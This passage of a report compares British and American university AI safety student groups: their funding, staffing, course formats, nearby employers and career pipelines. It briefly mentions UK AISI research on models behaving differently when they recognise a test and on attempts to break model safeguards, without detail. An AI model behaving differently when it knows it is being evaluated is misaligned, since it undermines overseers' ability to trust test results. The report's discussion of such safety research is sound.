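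The Edinburgh hub listed 13 talks in 2023 and one, by Bengio, in March 2024. The next was 18 months later, on 30 September 2025, and three more followed within three weeks. This pattern is what one would expect if a few energetic organisers left and others eventually replaced them, but the list may be incomplete, and the weekly discussions could have continued throughout.

A clearer example in the same directory is the group at Uppsala University in Sweden, which is inactive because its original organiser no longer has time. Imperial's society may have had a similar problem after 2022, since many of its most engaged members were on master's courses that typically last a year, but there is no public account of what happened.

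*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) describes two difficulties in founding a group. The founder has to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and the students best suited to the job are often busy with other ambitious plans. Somebody reviving a defunct group would face both, although an old mailing list or website might help. Chin and Rodskog's scheme to find and support new founders began in the United States, but Chin said in July 2026 that it was likely to expand abroad and would already accept referrals from other countries.

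The Durham and Edinburgh groups have some protection against losing their organisers to graduation. Durham's doctoral researchers are likely to stay longer than most undergraduates, and its union has a procedure for electing committees. Scottish honours degrees normally take four years, so Edinburgh's students have an extra year to learn the job and hand it over. Edinburgh also has members who work in the city and don't have to leave when a year group graduates. They can help keep the group running if some of them are willing to organise as well as attend.

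Paid staff would help, as they have at CAISH, but Safe AI London became inactive when the staff of the organisation supporting it chose other priorities. A cheaper precaution for a small society is to appoint next year's organisers by Easter, so that they can run a few sessions while the current organisers are still around to answer questions.

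## How does the British scene differ from the American one?

British and American groups differ most in how long their members' degrees last, how early students specialise and which employers are nearby, none of which the groups chose. They are otherwise much alike, teaching similar courses, often getting money from the same funder and sending people to the same fellowships. There is little evidence that British groups are more professional, more open to outsiders or mainly a source of staff for American employers.

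### The closest American matches

The best American comparisons for CAISH and OAISI are the groups at MIT and Harvard, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) began in 2022 and calls itself a club for people "worried about human extinction due to AI". The physicist Max Tegmark is its faculty adviser. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2023 that Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with roughly 50 other students on its fellowship programme. AISST has since put its membership at around 95, including students of law, business and government.

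The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a non-profit, supports both groups, much as Meridian supports CAISH. Four founders set it up in late 2022 to help local students into AI safety careers, as Kuhan, Trevor and colleagues explained in *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. CBAI does administrative work for the two groups and is their fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and holds money for clubs that are not legal entities.

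Durham's group has a closer match in VAISI at the University of Virginia. VAISI opened its autumn 2026 programme with an interest meeting and dinner on 26 August, then took applications for separate introductory fellowships on AI safety and AI policy. Durham AISI has much the same aims but covers policy within its seminars and reading groups. VAISI has started to call itself the Virginia AI Security Initiative, although parts of its website still use "Safety". The British government's institute made the same change in 2025.

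| Group | Organisation | Latest known introductory course | People from outside the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISH | Salaried directors employed by Meridian | Six weeks, with assignments | Professionals and academics can join |
| OAISI | Student committee and a programme manager | Six weeks, no homework | Visiting researchers welcome |
| MAIA | Student club supported by CBAI | Eight weeks, no homework | Boston-area researchers and students can join |
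| AISST | Student club supported by CBAI | Eight weeks, technical or policy | Some places on courses |
| Durham AISI | Student organisers and two doctoral researchers | Seminars and reading groups | At least one talk closed to outsiders |
| VAISI | University club | Separate safety and policy courses | Not stated |

CAISH and OAISI do not publish membership figures, so the idea that American groups are larger is unsupported. MAIA reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni, but MIT's club directory lists it with 127 members. The directory may count only people who registered through the university, while MAIA also admits outsiders.

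### Staff and money

Both Cambridges have a staffed non-profit, but salaried directors lead CAISH itself in England, while CBAI's staff in Massachusetts support clubs that have their own leaders. MAIA lists an executive board of seven and nine other organisers, and does not state whether any of them is paid. This documented difference between CAISH and MAIA does not extend to Britain and America as a whole, because OAISI's student committee is closer to MAIA's model than to CAISH's.

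The legal forms differ by country. CBAI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so donors in the United States can normally deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Meridian is a community interest company and lacks a charity's tax reliefs. This matters little while most of the money comes from one large grant-maker, but Meridian could find it harder to attract smaller donors.

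CBAI, in Massachusetts, has advertised higher pay than CAISH. CBAI's *Research Program Associate, AI Safety* (2026) offered $100,000 to $125,000 a year, while CAISH's advertised salaries in 2025 went up to £56,000, or about $75,000. The job titles are different and Boston is expensive, so an organiser there may not be much better off.

The British and American groups have the same main funder. MAIA names Coefficient Giving as a funder, and it also funded CAISH, OAISI and Meridian. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* and related entries record four grants to CBAI worth about $2.2 million, nearly twice the known grants to CAISH and Meridian. The largest, $1.17 million, was for the operating costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. The groups in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, therefore share the risk of relying on one funder.

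Smaller groups in either country can apply to Kairos, which took over Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety group organisers in July 2025. According to its application form, most groups will get a fiscal sponsor and a payment card with a spending limit, while those with their own legal entity will get grants. A student who founded a policy group at George Washington University wrote in *Reflections on Building an AI Policy Student Group* (2026) that Kairos provided a mentor and most of the group's money. There is therefore no evidence that British and American groups have different funders, at least among those that have disclosed theirs.

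### Shorter terms and narrower degrees

An undergraduate degree usually takes three years in England and four in the United States. English students apply to study a particular subject, whereas American students commonly choose their main subject after they arrive and take courses in several others. These differences are well documented, but it is only plausible that they affect AI safety groups.

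The American system lets students change subject partway through a degree. The founder at George Washington arrived in 2023 intending to study political science, became convinced of the importance of AI during 2024, and switched to mathematics. An Oxford law student who became convinced halfway through a degree would probably have to finish it and then look for a conversion course or a master's. This makes it more useful for a British group to reach students early and to offer them governance work that doesn't require a new degree.

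American students can sometimes earn academic credit for AI safety work. In spring 2023 the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students ran a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants from the university received research credits through the group's faculty adviser, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Participants who were new to AI safety also had to take the group's student-led class. No British group is known to offer credit, although Durham's advice on dissertations has a similar purpose.

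The longer American degree should also give groups there an extra year of each organiser's time, but it doesn't always. The founder of the George Washington University group finished in three years and left, and many science students at Oxford and Cambridge stay for a fourth year to take a master's degree.

The academic calendar probably has a more direct effect. The George Washington founder spent about a month publicising the group and recruiting organisers, and lost a third of the semester's teaching time. The same delay would take half of an Oxford term. MAIA could take applications until 23 September 2026, start its eight-week course the following week, and still finish well before the end of the semester. An eight-week course would fill a whole Oxford term, which may be why OAISI's lasted six weeks.

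### Who can take part

Like CAISH, several American groups have never limited themselves to students. MAIA accepts independent researchers and students from other universities as members if they live around Boston and have taken its introductory course or have equivalent experience. AISST invites non-student professionals to apply to its Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship, especially in summer.

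The best figures come from the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative in Atlanta, which in July 2026 published the backgrounds of everyone who had applied to its introductory courses in the previous academic year. In the autumn, 67 of the 244 applicants and 22 of the 80 people accepted were not students. In the spring, only six of the 115 applicants were not students, and the organisers did not explain the drop. No British group has released comparable numbers, and the idea that British groups are more open to working people is unsupported.

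It is also unclear whether British or American courses are harder to get into, because CAISH and OAISI have not published acceptance rates for their introductory courses. In the US, AISST has accepted about half of its applicants. Georgia Tech accepted 39% of applicants to its technical course and 23% to its policy course in the autumn, then more than three-quarters to each in the spring, when fewer people applied.

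The Boston groups separate technical and policy students more sharply than OAISI did. AISST expects people on its technical course to know the basics of machine learning, and the course leaves out governance. AISST runs a separate *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, for which previous work on technology policy is helpful but optional. OAISI taught everyone together for three weeks before dividing them. But Nottingham also runs two courses, and Harvard students can take both of theirs, so this is a choice by individual groups rather than a national difference.

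### Employers in London, Washington and San Francisco

Britain's strongest advantage is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. It has roughly 100 staff and £360 million of public money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure covers more than one year, but even spread over ten years it would come to about $48 million a year. So a student who wants to test AI models for a government has a better-funded employer in London than in Washington.

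The institute's staff measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, study whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and try to make chatbots explain how to build biological weapons. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

AISI's chief scientist, leaving after two years, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that people early in their careers had few better places to combine public service with advanced technical research. This was partly a recruitment pitch, but the chief scientist had previously worked at Google DeepMind and could compare the two organisations.

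Staff at the institute below senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and many have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The institute has no regulatory powers, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. Someone who wants to change how a company builds its next model may have more influence by working there.

London also has Google DeepMind's headquarters, Apollo Research, GovAI, the ARENA course and LASR Labs. Harrison listed the one-hour train journey to London among Cambridge's attractions. The San Francisco Bay Area has the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, and research organisations such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do. Its companies are larger, and there are more of them to choose from than in any British city.

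*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* (2026) puts London and Oxford in its first group of cities for AI safety talent, along with San Francisco, Berkeley and Washington. Boston and Cambridge get only "honorable mentions". The post gives no headcounts, so the ranking is an informed guess. Studying in America does not necessarily put a student near the American laboratories. Harvard is about 2,700 miles from San Francisco, not much less than its distance from London. A student at Oxford can visit a major AI company on a day trip, while a Harvard student cannot do the same with OpenAI's headquarters.

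Washington is a better place to look for a job in American policy than Cambridge, England, or Cambridge, Massachusetts. George Washington University's campus is three blocks from the White House. In its first semester, the university's new policy group hosted speakers from the Horizon Institute and TechCongress, which both help technical people find jobs in government. Members also toured the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the American counterpart to UK AISI, and spent 45 minutes with someone who helped write its guidelines on AI risk.

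British students have some equivalents, including GovAI's applied track and Arcadia's Orion programme. Washington students may find it easier to enter policy work, but the new group's founder was far from sure that it would change policy. Only a few members were likely to make a career of policy work, and building one in government could take a decade or more, by which time the most important decisions about AI might already have been made.

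### Harrison's view of Berkeley

Some organisers also see a difference in atmosphere. Harrison, then a co-director of CAISH, wrote in 2025 that Cambridge was intellectually intense without the "sometimes-intimidating 'deep-rationalist' feel of Berkeley". Rationalists here are members of a community that grew up around LessWrong and similar websites. They try to reason more accurately, for instance by putting probabilities on their beliefs and changing them when new evidence appears. Many were worried about AI long before the public was, and unusually many of them live in Berkeley. A newcomer there may meet people who use unfamiliar jargon and treat the main arguments about AI risk as settled.

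Harrison added a footnote saying that the sentence sounded too accusatory and that "gentle intensity" might better describe what Cambridge had. This was one organiser's impression, in a post meant to persuade people to apply for a job in Cambridge. The post also compared Cambridge only with Berkeley, which students in Atlanta or Virginia might find just as foreign.

The George Washington founder had a much warmer experience of the Bay Area. Kairos invited the founder to a four-day retreat there with other student organisers in January 2026, and several of them stayed in touch and ran a small AI policy conference in Washington that April. The founder does not mention feeling intimidated, but already wanted to "grab my fellow students by the shoulders and shake them" about AI, and so was probably well prepared for Berkeley.

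The same founder built a group that asks its members to share fewer beliefs than CAISH or OAISI does. They do not have to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, or even that human-level AI is possible. The group is part of the local chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, which prepares students for careers in foreign policy and national security, and it tries to balance Democratic and Republican speakers. Being part of a broader organization helped it reach students who would never have joined a club about human extinction, just as starting inside a general AI society had helped Oxford's first group. MAIA, which is openly for people worried about extinction, is more like CAISH than like this group.

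*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* also attributes "distinct identities and priorities" to Britain and the Bay Area, and argues that the resulting debate improves the work in both places. It does not describe those identities. A cultural difference is plausible, but the evidence is two short remarks, neither of which is about American student groups in general.

### Ideas that crossed the Atlantic

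The British and American groups are similar because they have copied one another from the start. In early 2022, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Virginia were all running the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, which had begun in Cambridge. MAIA, at MIT, still uses almost the same name for its course, *AI Safety Fundamentals*. The summer 2026 syllabus covers forecasts of AI progress, ways developers can give a system the wrong goal, technical approaches to safety and AI policy, most of which would be familiar to an Oxford student.

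The groups have reached similar conclusions about teaching as well. MAIA sets no work outside its weekly meetings, and participants in OAISI's course also did all the reading during sessions. Georgia Tech's organisers found that many participants skipped the reading or stopped coming, and about half of the technical students had left by the end. The organisers are now considering moving the reading into the sessions.

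Programming courses have spread between Britain and America in both directions. The first bootcamp in Cambridge, England, used Redwood Research's MLAB syllabus, as did CBAI's first. MAIA and CBAI now run CAMBRIA, a bootcamp that, like ARBOx, follows London's ARENA course. Georgia Tech tried a looser version, with about 40 people working through an ARENA-style curriculum and getting help on request. Only two of them still work with the group, and the organisers concluded that such a demanding course needs close contact with teachers. They have since helped ARENA write shorter exercises, including some on emergent misalignment.

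The Berkeley organisers of SPAR, a remote research programme, drew on the Oxford students' Labs and a similar Stanford programme. They attracted 12 supervisors and chose 38 participants, 21 of whom were not Berkeley students. The Oxford organisers had helped to assign tasks, but the Berkeley organisers left this to the supervisors. This saved time, though they later regretted that they could not easily tell which projects were going wrong. SPAR is still an American programme, now run by Kairos, and British students can apply to it.

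### Do British groups mainly supply American employers?

No group in Britain has published a full list of where its former members work. CAISH comes closest, naming seven places: UK AISI, DeepMind, GovAI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, MATS and CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley. The first four have their main offices in Britain, but DeepMind belongs to Google, so counting by ownership, four of the seven are American. The list is undated, uses UK AISI's old name and doesn't say how many people went to each place.

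MAIA's list looks quite different. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the American government's AI centre, all American. Members of British groups are therefore plausibly more likely than MIT's to work in Britain. The claim that British groups mainly train people for American employers is unsupported.

People move between the two scenes in both directions. Nick Marsh of OAISI and Sambhav Maheshwari of CAISH both went on to American organisations. Xander Davies went the other way, choosing UK AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. At 25 he was leading a team that tries to break through models' safeguards. He is almost certainly the Xander who helped found CBAI. Members of Georgia Tech's group have won places on ERA in Cambridge and the Pivotal Fellowship in London, so some American students start their careers through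 British programmes. UK AISI's chief scientist is moving back to the Bay Area to start a research non-profit, but he is doing so for family reasons, and his move is weak evidence about recent graduates.

Immigration rules make it harder for British students to follow Marsh. CBAI required participants in its spring 2026 research fellowship to have an American work permit already. The permits it gave as examples were for foreign students at American universities, so a British student at Oxford would normally have been ineligible. The summer fellowship was attractive, with a $10,000 stipend for nine weeks and free housing for people from elsewhere, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. ERA, by contrast, helps with visas, as *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* advertised for an earlier round, so an American can come to Cambridge more easily than a British student can go to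 CBAI.

Larger American programmes can avoid the visa problem. MATS ran its autumn 2026 fellowship in both Berkeley and London, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, and offered immigration support to people going to Berkeley. A British participant could join an American programme without leaving Britain. Permanent jobs in America are harder to take up, because the main visa for skilled graduates has an annual cap and an employer may fail to get one for someone it wants to hire. These rules probably keep some people in Britain, but nobody has measured how many.

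A gift of computing power has given researchers another reason to stay in Britain. On 15 October 2026 the American chip company Nvidia announced that it would donate $250 million of computing for AI safety research there, at $50 million a year for five years. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) names three of the recipients: Imperial College London, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, and the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which Imperial, Oxford and University College London founded. Imperial has not said which of its departments or projects will benefit.

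One year of Nvidia's donation would cover the basic $2,000 computing budget of 25,000 MARS teams. But none of the named recipients is a student group, and Cambridge is not one of the three universities that founded the new laboratory. An Oxford student is most likely to benefit by joining the laboratory as a doctoral researcher or finding a supervisor there for a summer project.

The gift could make a British doctorate more attractive to someone who would otherwise need a company's computers for their experiments. It doesn't pay salaries or give academics access to companies' unreleased models. UK AISI's chief scientist still thought some research was easiest inside an AI company, particularly when it required full access to the most advanced systems. But he had come to believe that the companies' safety teams were pursuing a fairly narrow set of ideas, and that independent researchers had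 far more to contribute than he had assumed when he left DeepMind.
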